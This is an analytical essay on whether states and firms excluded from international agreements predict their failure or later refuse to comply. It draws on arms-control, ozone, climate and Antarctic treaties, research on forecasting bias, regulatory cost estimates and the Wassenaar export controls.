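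In 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed an earlier version of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It would have removed Soviet missiles from Europe but left 100 warheads on missiles in Asia, within range of China and Japan. Both countries objected, and in July 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the Asian missiles as well. We can't know whether the earlier plan would have caused the trouble its critics feared, because the parties changed it. If an objection leads to a better agreement, there is no failure to confirm it, and someone scoring it later might even count it as a false alarm.

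Once the treaty covered Asia, China had little reason to criticise it, because its two strongest rivals had given up a type of missile that China could still build. From the 1990s China built a large force of these missiles, many of them opposite Taiwan. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

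The parties noticed the problem before the treaty broke down. In October 2007 the United States and Russia jointly invited other states to accept the same limits, without success. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied this and made its own accusations about American missile-defence launchers in Romania. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave the treaty, he mentioned China as well as Russia. The withdrawal took effect in August 2019.

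The treaty broke down over a dispute between its parties, but China, an outsider, added to the United States' reasons for leaving. The formal American case rested entirely on Russia's violation, and NATO governments endorsed that case. If Russia had complied, Washington would have found it much harder to leave. But the United States had put up with the alleged violation for several years, and the freedom to match China made leaving more attractive. American conduct since then fits this explanation. In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher for previously banned missiles to the Philippines, where it could threaten Chinese forces.

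China does not seem to have predicted in 1987 that its missiles would help to end the INF Treaty. It probably didn't know, since it had few missiles of the relevant kinds and its build-up was still years away. It also would not have gained by giving a warning, which might have prompted the United States and the Soviet Union to demand that it join. When the treaty was in danger in 2018, China urged the United States to stay in and rejected suggestions that China should accept limits too.

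An excluded rival's silence about an agreement is therefore reassuring only if the agreement harms that rival. China was gaining from the INF Treaty and would probably have stayed silent whether the treaty lasted ten years or a hundred, so its silence was almost no evidence of how long the treaty would last. A forecaster would have learned more by asking what China would be able to build in twenty years.

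### The four cases compared

| Agreement | What the outsider predicted, and where | What happened | Kind of failure | Did the outsider bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | China (statement of 31 July 1963) and France (de Gaulle's public remarks): the arms race would continue | The parties tested more than before, but underground. The treaty is still in force | Inadequacy on the arms race; partial defeat from outside on fallout | Not the parties' underground tests. Yes for at least 64 atmospheric tests |
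| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | India (UN and Geneva speeches): no disarmament by the nuclear states, and so no end to the spread of weapons | Arsenals grew until 1986, then shrank. Nine states have nuclear weapons and about 190 are parties | Inadequacy on disarmament; limited defeat from outside on the spread of weapons | Not the slow disarmament. Partly the spread, through its own tests and Pakistan's response |
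| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Israel (Netanyahu's speech to Congress): Iran would cheat, or wait for the limits to expire | Iran complied until the United States left, then expanded its programme | Breakdown among the parties | Partly, by lobbying, though Trump had already promised to leave |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | China: apparently no prediction of failure | Russia allegedly cheated and the United States withdrew in 2019 | Breakdown among the parties | It contributed by building missiles, without predicting the result |

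Turning the table into a score would be a mistake, because the outsiders made several predictions about each agreement. India could be called right or wrong depending on whether the test is disarmament or the number of nuclear states. The result also depends on the date, since the same forecast by Netanyahu looked poor in 2017 and much better in 2019. The cases aren't independent either, since all four concern nuclear weapons and the United States was a party to every agreement.

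These cases are also famous, and agreements often become famous because they fail. Suppose outsiders object to 50 agreements, of which 10 fail and 40 hold. If historians write about 8 of the failures but only 4 of the agreements that held, a reader will see that the objectors were right in 8 cases out of 12, although they were right in only 10 out of all 50. The 1971 treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the seabed is still in force, though France never joined, and few people outside the field have heard of it.

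## Do states left out of the negotiation refuse to comply later?

The main objectors to the ozone treaty of 1987, the Copenhagen climate accord of 2009 and the Antarctic Treaty all later joined the same agreement or its successor. India and China held out for money before joining the ozone treaty, and got it. Malaysia campaigned against the Antarctic Treaty for two decades and joined even though it got little of what it asked for.

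These histories count against an argument that excluded states often make, and that lies behind some of the present complaints about AI. It has four steps:

1. A small group writes a rule without the states it affects.
2. Those states regard the rule as illegitimate, meaning that it has no claim on their obedience.
3. States obey rules largely because they regard them as legitimate, so these states will not obey.
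4. The agreement needs their obedience, so it fails.

The lawyer Thomas Franck made the best-known argument for the third step in 1990. He argued that a rule pulls states towards compliance when they believe it came about through a proper process. Albin (2002) applied similar reasoning to global public goods, arguing that negotiators must take more account of fairness to manage such goods effectively.

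An agreement can unjustly exclude states and still succeed. An excluded state may obey a rule it resents because it would lose trade by disobeying. It may also disobey without harming the agreement, if the agreement never depended on it. If states stay out because the procedure was unfair, a fairer procedure should bring them in even on the same terms, and better terms alone should not be enough.

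### The ozone treaty's price of entry

In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals then common in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Each party would freeze its consumption at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year could wait ten years. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) records that the organisers had invited every state. China took part and India sent observers. Both then declined to join, objecting mainly to the terms, but neither had been excluded from the negotiation.

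*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) reports that rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of the CFCs. China and India wanted those countries to pay the whole extra cost of switching to substitutes. India also feared depending on substitutes that only Western companies could make. Both countries had been investing in CFCs, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four.

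Their refusal was a serious threat to the treaty. Pfluger cites a projection that growing demand in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the world's 1986 production even if all four kept to the protocol's lenient schedule. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director and a defender of the treaty, was also worried. He told a meeting of the parties in London in June 1990 that there could be no meaningful protocol without incentives for these countries, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

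The London meeting created a fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain likewise promised at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported that the United States would pay a quarter of the total. Under UNEP's *Decision II/8*, the money would cover "all agreed incremental costs" of developing parties, meaning the extra costs of complying that a committee had accepted.

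Developing countries also got seven of the fourteen seats on that committee. If the committee couldn't reach a consensus, a decision needed a two-thirds majority that included most of the donors and most of the developing countries, so the donors could not outvote them.

India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese colleague promised to recommend the new text at home. China accepted the amended treaty on 14 June 1991 (ECOLEX, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*), and India became a party on 19 June 1992 (Chronicle India, *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*). Thirteen developing countries joined in the year after the London meeting (UNEP, *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*). In December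 1992 a British minister told Parliament about a "US$240 million fund" (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 December 1992 vol 215 c302W*), so the larger sum had become the working figure by then.

World consumption of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do, fell by about three quarters between 1986 and 1995, according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*, though rich countries made most of the early cuts. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the fund had paid out $3.9 billion by 2025 and that developing countries have phased out CFCs. The fund has an interest in reporting its own success, but the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that criticises the fund for spending too little, agrees in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that developing countries are ahead of schedule on HCFCs, the chemicals that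 first replaced CFCs.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and in 2019 they traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again. The illegal factories appeared about twenty years after China had joined on terms it helped to negotiate, so unfair treatment in 1987 is unlikely to explain them. Low production costs and weak local enforcement are more plausible causes.

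India kept complaining as a member of the treaty. *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reported that India expected about $2 billion from the fund and had received just over $10 million. India still stayed in the treaty, and Down To Earth later put its receipts at about $40 million. The fund has kept growing. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reported a replenishment of just under $1 billion for 2024 to 2026, and in July 2026 UNEP had estimates of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for the next three years. Part of the increase pays for cuts in other gases, which the parties added to the treaty in 2016.

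China and India had said they would not join unless others paid. As with the complaints about Soviet missiles in Asia, the parties met the objection, so nobody can say what would have happened if they had not. The objection was useful mainly because the parties learned from it what to offer while they could still offer it.

### The Copenhagen Accord

The UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009 comes closer to a test of exclusion. Two working groups open to all parties had been drafting texts for two years. *Copenhagen Highlights* records that many countries protested when the Danish hosts proposed their own texts on 16 December. India said only the working groups' texts should guide the talks. Sudan, speaking for the developing countries, refused to rubber-stamp a text that came "out of the blue". Bolivia objected to the substance as well as the procedure.

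On the Friday, two days after defending open procedure, India helped to write a text that came from neither working group. According to the Deccan Herald, it wrote the text with the United States, China, Brazil and South Africa, and about 25 countries saw it before the full conference did.

The Copenhagen Accord set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and let each country choose its own pledge to cut emissions. Inside Climate News' *Obama’s Copenhagen Pact Unravels* reports that President Obama announced it to the press at about 10.30 p.m., before most delegates had discussed it. Stabroek News' *Some poor nations slam accord* (2009) quotes Tuvalu's delegate, Ian Fry, as saying, "Tuvalu cannot accept this document". Venezuela, Bolivia and Cuba said the accord would not help against global warming. Sudan's negotiator called it a suicide pact and compared it to the Holocaust, according to Euronews'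 *Salvaged climate deal fails to impress* (2009).

The conference's consensus rule gave a few objectors the power to prevent it from adopting the accord, so it only "took note" of the text. But Tuvalu could not have undone anyone else's cuts by refusing to comply, because it has about 11,000 people and its emissions are too small to affect the climate. Its exclusion was still arguably a grave injustice, since rising seas could make the country uninhabitable.

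About 140 states eventually associated themselves with the accord, but others, including Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela, did not. In 2010 the US government confirmed that it was withholding climate aid from Bolivia (about $3 million) and Ecuador (about $2.5 million) because they had opposed the accord, but neither country changed its position to get the money.

Most of the accord's contents passed into later agreements.

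| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature goal | Below 2°C, with a review by 2015 that would consider 1.5°C | The same | Well below 2°C, with efforts to stay below 1.5°C |
| Emissions | Each state chooses its own pledge | The same pledges, under the UN process | New national pledges every five years |
| Money for developing countries | $30 billion for 2010–12 and a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020 | The same | $100 billion a year continued to 2025 |
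| Status | The conference took note of it | The conference adopted it over Bolivia's objection | A treaty |

Cancún is the best evidence in these cases that procedure matters. The Mexican hosts consulted widely and avoided surprise texts. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Cuba and Sudan then did not block most of the terms they had denounced a year earlier, and only Bolivia still objected. But other things had also changed. The Cancún text included things developing countries wanted, such as a new climate fund and an adaptation committee, and after a year without a better offer they may have lowered their expectations.

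The objectors were right that the pledges under the Copenhagen Accord were too weak. In November 2010 the UN Environment Programme estimated that annual emissions in 2020 would have to be about 44 billion tonnes for a likely chance of staying below 2°C. It projected 49 to 53 billion tonnes with the pledges and 56 billion without them. Anyone could check this objection by adding up the pledges, whether it came from Tuvalu, which wanted a strong agreement, or from Venezuela, which depends on oil exports and had less reason to want one.

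The argument from legitimacy was a poor guide to which states would comply. Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba and Sudan objected in Copenhagen but all later joined the Paris Agreement, and none of them had left it by January 2026. The United States, which had led the small group in Copenhagen, left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

### Malaysia and the Antarctic club

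Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and freezes all territorial claims. Any UN member can join, but only "consultative" parties can vote, and a newcomer has to do substantial research in Antarctica before the others will give it a vote.

India was an early critic. In 1956 and again in 1958, it asked the UN General Assembly to discuss Antarctica, without success, according to a UN record of a 1983 debate. It later chose to qualify as a voting party to the Antarctic Treaty instead. It sent an expedition to the continent in 1981 and gained voting status in September 1983.

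Malaysia took up the complaint at almost the same time. Its prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, raised it in a speech to the General Assembly in 1982, and the following year his government put Antarctica on the UN's agenda. The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* described this as a cautious first step on behalf of many developing countries. *The United Nations and Antarctica, 2005* (Beck, 2006) reports that the Assembly debated Antarctica every year, then every second year, then every third. In November 2005 its First Committee accepted amendments from Malaysia itself and stopped setting a date for the next debate.

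The treaty's members changed some things in those years. From 1983 they let non-voting parties attend their meetings. They also published more of their papers and admitted more states to the vote, so there are now 29 voting parties, up from the original 12. In 1991 they banned mining, after giving up a 1988 convention that would have regulated it. Malaysia's criticism probably led them to open the meetings sooner, because they wanted to show the UN that they were not a secret club. Australia and France, which turned against the convention in 1989, did more than Malaysia to bring about the mining ban.

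Malaysia joined the Antarctic Treaty on 31 October 2011, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1959 Antarctic Treaty*, although the core of its complaint had not been addressed. Voting still depends on research that poor countries struggle to afford, the territorial claims are frozen but not given up, and the UN has no authority over the continent. The Antarctic Sun's *Growing membership* reported that Malaysia joined without a vote and hoped to qualify for one later.

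Most of the change was on Malaysia's side. Tepper and Haward (2005), in *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica*, trace its shift from challenging the treaty to working with the treaty's members. They attribute Malaysia's position to both domestic politics and foreign interests, and note that Mahathir, who had started the campaign, eventually recommended that Malaysia join. By then Malaysian scientists were working in Antarctica on other countries' expeditions, and membership would let Malaysia mount its own, according to Asian Scientist's *Malaysia To Accede To 1959 Antarctic Treaty & Madrid Protocol* (2011).

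Between its first motion at the UN and its accession to the Antarctic Treaty 28 years later, Malaysia does not appear to have done anything in Antarctica that the treaty forbids. It lacked the means and had little reason to. Malaysia was right that a small group of states had given itself control of a continent, but its objection did not endanger the treaty.

### Does fair procedure make states comply?

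Researchers have tried to measure the effect of fairness more systematically. Most of them have measured something other than compliance.

Wagner and Druckman (2010), in *Procedural Justice, Problem Solving, and Negotiation Outcomes*, examined eleven negotiations between governments. They coded the negotiators' statements for signs of fair procedure, such as openness and a fair hearing, and compared these with the outcomes. Fairer procedures tended to go with agreements that benefited both sides. Albin and Druckman, in *Procedures matter*, found a similar association in 22 trade negotiations.

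These samples are small. To be statistically significant by the usual test, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 (where 1 is a perfect correlation) with eleven cases, or about 0.42 with 22. A modest effect of fairness would therefore probably go unnoticed, and any effect that does pass the test is likely to look larger than it is. Causation may also run the other way, because negotiators find it easier to be open and polite when their governments want nearly the same thing.

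A more basic problem is that these studies don't measure compliance. *Negotiating effectively*, Albin and Druckman's study of environmental talks, defines an effective negotiation by how much the parties agreed on, how long they took and how comprehensive the text was. States could still disobey a treaty that scored well on all three. All of these studies also examine only the states that took part in the talks, so they can't show how excluded states behave.

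Druckman and Albin measured something closer to compliance in a 2011 study of 16 peace agreements from the early 1990s. They rated how well the parties had implemented each agreement and how long it lasted over the next five years. Difficult conflicts did less damage to agreements that gave principles of justice a central place, and equal treatment was the principle that mattered most. But the study measured the fairness of the terms, not of the procedure, and a government may keep an agreement because the terms give it a fair share.

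Laboratory and classroom studies fit the argument from legitimacy better. In two correlational studies, Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler's *Procedural justice in negotiation* found that people were more willing to accept the result of a bilateral negotiation when they thought the process had been fair. The subjects played lawyers for a homeowner and a contractor, so the finding may not apply to a foreign ministry, which answers to a cabinet, a parliament and an army and has years to reconsider.

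One case study, *The Role of Justice in Compliance Behavior*, examines West Germany under the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the 1960s to the 1980s and argues that its sense of injustice influenced how it complied. West Germany had no seat on the Geneva committee that drafted the treaty, and it complained that the text favoured the nuclear powers and their industries. It joined in 1975 and never built a bomb. But in the same year it agreed to sell Brazil a complete set of nuclear technology over American objections. A state with a grievance may do only what an agreement requires, which falls short of refusal and would be easy to miss in a count of violations.

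The ozone treaty supports the rival explanation, that states comply because of power, payment and enforcement. Besides creating the fund, the treaty banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the ban was meant to stop factories from moving to those countries. The ban also made staying out expensive. Pfluger concludes that payments were the main reason China and India joined and that the threat of sanctions helped, especially with India. Few officials in India wanted the treaty for its own sake. The environment ministry thought complying would be costly and unpopular, and many small businesses feared bankruptcy.

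Yet the London meeting changed several things at once, so it is hard to say what each contributed. Suppose a government will join only if the benefits are worth more than 10 to it. The fund is worth 7, avoiding the trade ban is worth 2, and equal votes on the committee are worth 2. The total is 11, so it joins. If any one of the three were missing, the total would be 9 or less and it would stay out. Dropping the equal votes would therefore lose the country just as surely as dropping the fund, even though the fund is by far the largest benefit and could naturally be called the main reason for joining.

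High compliance by a formerly excluded state may not show that it came to accept the rules as legitimate or that anyone enforced them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly keep their treaties because most treaties they sign require little beyond what they would have done anyway. For example, a country that chose its own pledge in Copenhagen could keep it easily.

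The evidence that unfair procedure makes states refuse to comply is weak. There is considerably stronger evidence that money and trade penalties get states to join, though it depends heavily on the ozone treaty. Fair procedure seems to matter most when the terms are already nearly acceptable, as they may have been for most of the objectors at Cancún.

### Which objectors join and which stay out

India objected, with good reason, that both the ozone treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were discriminatory. It joined the ozone treaty within five years but has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because of what each would have required it to give up. Refrigerators work equally well with other chemicals, and someone else could pay for the change. But no amount of funding could have given India a substitute for nuclear weapons as long as China had them.

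The wording of a complaint is a poor guide to whether the objector will eventually join. A better guide is whether the objector wants to do what the agreement restricts or wants something the parties could give it. Malaysia had no use for a military base in Antarctica, and a research programme was eventually enough to satisfy it. China wanted refrigerators for a billion people, which could be made without CFCs. France wanted to test nuclear weapons, and the American offer of possible nuclear help in 1963 did not persuade it to sign the test ban.

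An objector that makes a specific demand the other parties could meet is probably bargaining, which means it will refuse only until the terms change. Its objection can still be sincere, as India's resentment of the original protocol clearly was. Vague demands are harder to interpret, because "a more inclusive process" could mean one more seat in the negotiations or a veto over everything.

The parties must also be willing to pay, and usually they are willing only if they need the objector. The ozone treaty's members put up $240 million because China and India could have undone their work. Nobody made Malaysia or Tuvalu a comparable offer, though Tuvalu did receive sympathy. Weak objectors tend to join late and on the terms available, since the agreement goes on without them and they gain little by staying outside.

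Japan and Australia, which want reliable access to chips and a say in standards, would probably join an AI agreement that offered both. No similar offer would win over a company determined to train larger models than the agreement allows, unless somebody paid it to stop.

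## How accurate are predictions by firms and others with a stake?

Firms and governments with a stake in a rule have often been right that it would cause trouble but wrong about how much. Their predictions have been most accurate when they pointed to a specific flaw in the rule's text, and least accurate when they estimated the cost of complying. Some of the error is probably deliberate, but experiments suggest that people also sincerely expect what they want to happen, even when this bias costs them money.

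### Do people expect what they want?

In a 1932 survey on the American presidential election, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) cites the survey as an early example of people expecting the outcome they prefer, a pattern that later researchers found in many elections and sports. Some voters may come to prefer a candidate who looks likely to win, so the pattern doesn't prove that wanting an outcome makes people expect it.

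Experiments can isolate the effect of wanting an outcome by giving people a reason to want it. In the most common design, participants learn what share of a pack of cards is marked, then predict whether they will draw a marked card. Drawing one wins money in some rounds and loses it in others. Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples totalling 841 people and found that the odds of predicting a marked card were 2.26 times as high when people wanted to draw one. An effect of that size would raise the share of people predicting a marked card from 40 to 60 per cent.

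When researchers asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, the effect disappeared, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples. This may be partly because people who know that half the cards are marked can answer "50 per cent". In more realistic tasks, such as judging who would win a darts or trivia contest, wanting an outcome raised the probability people gave it by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Results varied widely across the five experiments that used such tasks.

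Governments that object to an agreement almost always make yes-or-no predictions. A foreign minister says that a pact will not work, and rarely gives a probability of failure such as 35 per cent. Yes-or-no predictions were the kind most prone to bias in laboratory experiments.

*The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, reports six newer studies of the bias, some of which used races between toy cars. The researchers gave participants a reason to prefer one team and let them judge how fast each car looked. Participants leaned towards predicting the outcome they wanted, especially when the evidence was evenly balanced. The researchers had also expected more bias on courses full of obstacles, where luck matters more, but the results didn't support this overall. Their starting idea was that people judge evidence fairly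 well but let their hopes decide when a prediction feels like a guess. Predictions about a new international agreement could easily feel that way, since there are decent arguments on both sides.

### Does paying for accuracy help?

If people did not believe their own biased forecasts, paying them for accuracy should remove the bias. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of one game, and promised each a gift certificate of either $5 or $50 for a correct answer. About half had to predict their own team's game. Of these, 81.0 per cent picked their own team when offered $5 and 75.7 per cent when offered $50, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

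Some of those fans had good reason to pick their team, because bookmakers also thought it was stronger. But fans of the weaker team were far more likely than neutral fans to predict that it would win. The bias persisted among the 313 participants whose answers to follow-up questions suggested that they really believed their predictions. Fifty dollars is very little compared with the value of a chip licence, so the experiment can't show what a larger reward would do.

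Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, collected fans' predictions every week of the 2008 season. The fans stayed too optimistic to the end, even though they were paid for accuracy and saw the results. Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* describes a survey in which the bias was visible without any results, because fans of the league's 32 teams forecast an average of 9.6 wins for their own team, or 307 wins altogether, in a season of only 256 games. The same reasoning applies to governments. If Washington gives a pact an 80 per cent chance of lasting and Beijing gives it 30 per cent, at least one is far off, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

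Fear of a loss seems to produce more wishful thinking than hope of a gain. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) paid people to identify which of two patterns had appeared on a screen. One of the patterns could bring an electric shock or a loss of money, whatever the participant answered. Over four experiments with 1,114 people, participants correctly identified 78.1 per cent of the harmless patterns but 69.8 per cent of the threatening ones. The gap ranged from about 4 to about 17 percentage points across the experiments. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, participants showed wishful thinking about losses but were somewhat pessimistic about gains.

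Higher pay reduced the bias only in a task where people could improve their answers by working harder, by counting dots. Engelmann and colleagues also report that earlier laboratory studies, most of which offered gains, had mixed results, and that one early finding of wishful thinking did not replicate.

A state that expects to lose from an agreement is in the position of someone threatened with a shock, and may sincerely underestimate the agreement's chances. The signatories' confidence deserves similar suspicion, because they stand to lose if the agreement fails. However, participants in these experiments answered alone within seconds or minutes, while government analysts can spend months on a forecast. Whether the analysts correct the bias or find better arguments for it probably depends on whether their minister wants to hear bad news.

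### Self-serving judgement in bargaining

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a mock lawsuit used to study a related bias. Forty-nine pairs of business students bargained over a $100,000 claim from a motorcycle accident. The researchers randomly made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and gave both the same 27 pages of evidence. Each student also guessed what a judge who had read the same pages awarded, and earned a reward for a close guess. If a pair didn't settle within 30 minutes, the judge's award applied, and delay cost both sides legal fees.

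On average, plaintiffs guessed an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, and 65 per cent of pairs settled. Among pairs who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was only $4,676 and 96 per cent settled. In earlier experiments, warning students about the bias had made no difference, because they expected to see it in their opponents but not in themselves.

Since the roles were random, the plaintiffs can't have had better cases or known more about the law. Being on one side changed how they read the evidence. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had already found that negotiators with more biased ideas of a fair deal went through longer simulated strikes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also describes a field study that found a self-serving bias in negotiations between teachers'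 unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

The effect may be smaller than these studies suggest. An experiment Babcock and Loewenstein published with two colleagues in 1995 compared students who learned their role before reading the evidence with students who learned it afterwards. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner 2019) repeated the experiment. Participants who learned their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which is fair given the direction of the effect but generous given its size.

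A foreign ministry nearly always knows which side it is on before it reads a draft agreement, like the students who settled less often.

### Experts without an obvious stake

Political forecasting is hard for everyone, so an interested party's bad forecast isn't necessarily a result of its interest. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over nearly two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts typically gave the probabilities that something, such as a country's defence spending, would rise, fall or stay about the same.

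As a group, the experts did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal probabilities, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Outcomes they considered impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several. Experts the media often consulted were, if anything, less accurate than obscure ones.

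The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock made experts look worse than they are by asking only hard questions, on which they disagreed. This is a reasonable criticism of the claim that experts know nothing, and Tetlock found that undergraduates did far worse than the experts. The objection matters less here, because whether a new agreement will last is also a hard question.

Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, which an American intelligence research agency began funding in 2011, showed that some people forecast consistently better than others and that short training helps. Researchers could score the forecasts because they included numbers and dates. Foreign ministries almost never make predictions that can be scored this way, so nobody knows which of them forecast well.

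### What regulations were expected to cost

Businesses often predict that a rule will be ruinously expensive. The best-known study of such predictions, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), deals mostly with regulators' own advance estimates. It compares these with what 28 rules turned out to cost, most of them concerning the environment or safety at work in the United States. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 25 per cent of the later figure. By that standard, regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

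Regulators did better on the cost of each unit of pollution control. The two main federal agencies in the sample overestimated unit cost about as often as they underestimated it. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to spend $1 million each, for a total of $1 billion. If only 600 install the equipment, because the others have already cleaned up or are ignoring the rule, the total is $600 million even though the agency was right about the price. The rule's benefits will also be smaller than expected. In a 2006 follow-up, Harrington found that regulators tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, with no clear bias in the ratio between them.

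Later reviews found weaker evidence that costs are overestimated. The White House budget office concluded in 2005 that agencies had overestimated costs only slightly more often than underestimated them. In 2014, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined five of its own rules in detail. Several pointed towards overestimates, but the agency had too little data for a firm conclusion.

Industry's estimates of what regulation will cost have often been much higher than the regulators'. In 1974, when the American government proposed strict limits on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer, a study for the plastics industry put the losses at $65 billion to $90 billion, on the assumption that producers couldn't meet the limit and would have to close. The government's own contractor estimated about $1 billion. Producers soon found ways to capture the gas, and Congress's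 Office of Technology Assessment later put their spending at under $300 million.

A less extreme example is the cleaner petrol that stations in some American cities had to sell from 1995. The EPA expected it to cost 3 to 5 cents more a gallon, and the American Petroleum Institute expected 8 to 14 cents more. The actual increase was about 2 cents.

Lobbying explains part of the difference. A company gains if a high estimate weakens a rule, and it can hide its true costs more easily than a regulator can discover them. But regulators overestimate too, and they have less reason to. Companies and regulators both tend to base their estimates on the equipment that exists when a rule is proposed, although the rule gives companies a reason to invent something cheaper. Early estimates may also be for a stricter draft than the final rule. An industry may be right that a draft would cost $5 billion,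 for example, even if the government then relaxes it and the final version costs $1 billion.

Campaigners for regulation tend to publicise industry's most embarrassing forecasts, so famous cases probably exaggerate how wrong industry usually is. Nobody has a random sample of industry estimates. Retrospective studies can also miss costs, for example by surveying only the factories that stayed open.

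Readers can't correct industry's cost estimates by dividing them all by the same number, because some are exaggerated far more than others. The petrol estimate was roughly four to six times too high, while the vinyl chloride estimate was more than 200 times too high.

A regulator's forecast can be too optimistic, and an industry with a stake can be right to object. In 2007 Congress required oil companies to use growing amounts of cellulosic biofuel, made from materials such as straw and wood, including 500 million gallons in 2012. Hardly anyone was producing it, so the EPA reduced the 2012 requirement to about 8.7 million gallons. The oil industry wanted biofuel to fail, but its trade group, the American Petroleum Institute, was right that even this amount was unrealistic. Companies produced about 20,000 gallons. In January 2013 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's projection because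 the agency had let its wish to promote the fuel influence a forecast that was supposed to be neutral.

### The controls on intrusion software

Technical objections have a better record, at least in one well-documented case. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 in 2013, that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology. Each state then controls exports of the listed items under its own laws. In December 2013 the group added to its lists tools for *intrusion software*, meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or make the computer run someone else's instructions. Governments wanted to stop companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team from selling spyware to repressive regimes. The security researchers and most of the firms the controls would affect had no part in the negotiations.

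The controls were meant to spare researchers by covering only the systems that create or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. But a researcher who finds a flaw in a program often has to show its maker how an attacker could use it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The controls exempted published information, but researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. A researcher in Berlin might therefore need an export licence to send Google a working attack privately, but not to publish the same attack where criminals could read it.

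Sergey Bratus and other researchers pointed out the problem in 2014. The protests grew in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply the controls. The draft received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google predicted that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, for its ordinary security work. Others predicted that researchers would stop sharing their findings, which would make everyone's computers less safe.

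Google and other firms had a commercial interest in avoiding paperwork. But some critics, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had campaigned against the spyware trade, and anyone could check the argument against the text. An early sign of the predicted side effects came in September 2015, when Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest it had planned to sponsor, because its lawyers could not easily work out how to comply with Japan's version of the controls.

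The Commerce Department abandoned its draft, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. They agreed to little that year. In December 2017, after security specialists such as Katie Moussouris had joined the American delegation, the members made larger changes. They exempted technology exchanged for *vulnerability disclosure* (reporting flaws to those who can fix them) and for responding to cyber attacks. They also narrowed the wording on software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, so that it referred to "command and control" instead. The United States adopted the controls in an October 2021 rule, with further exceptions.

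The researchers were right that the text covered work its drafters had not meant to restrict, and the governments' amendment is good evidence of this. Their forecast of widespread damage is harder to judge. The United States never applied the original version. The European Union did so from the end of 2014, and security research there continued, although any decisions not to report flaws would have gone unrecorded. Some of the alarm was about the American draft, which was stricter than the text the 41 states had agreed on.

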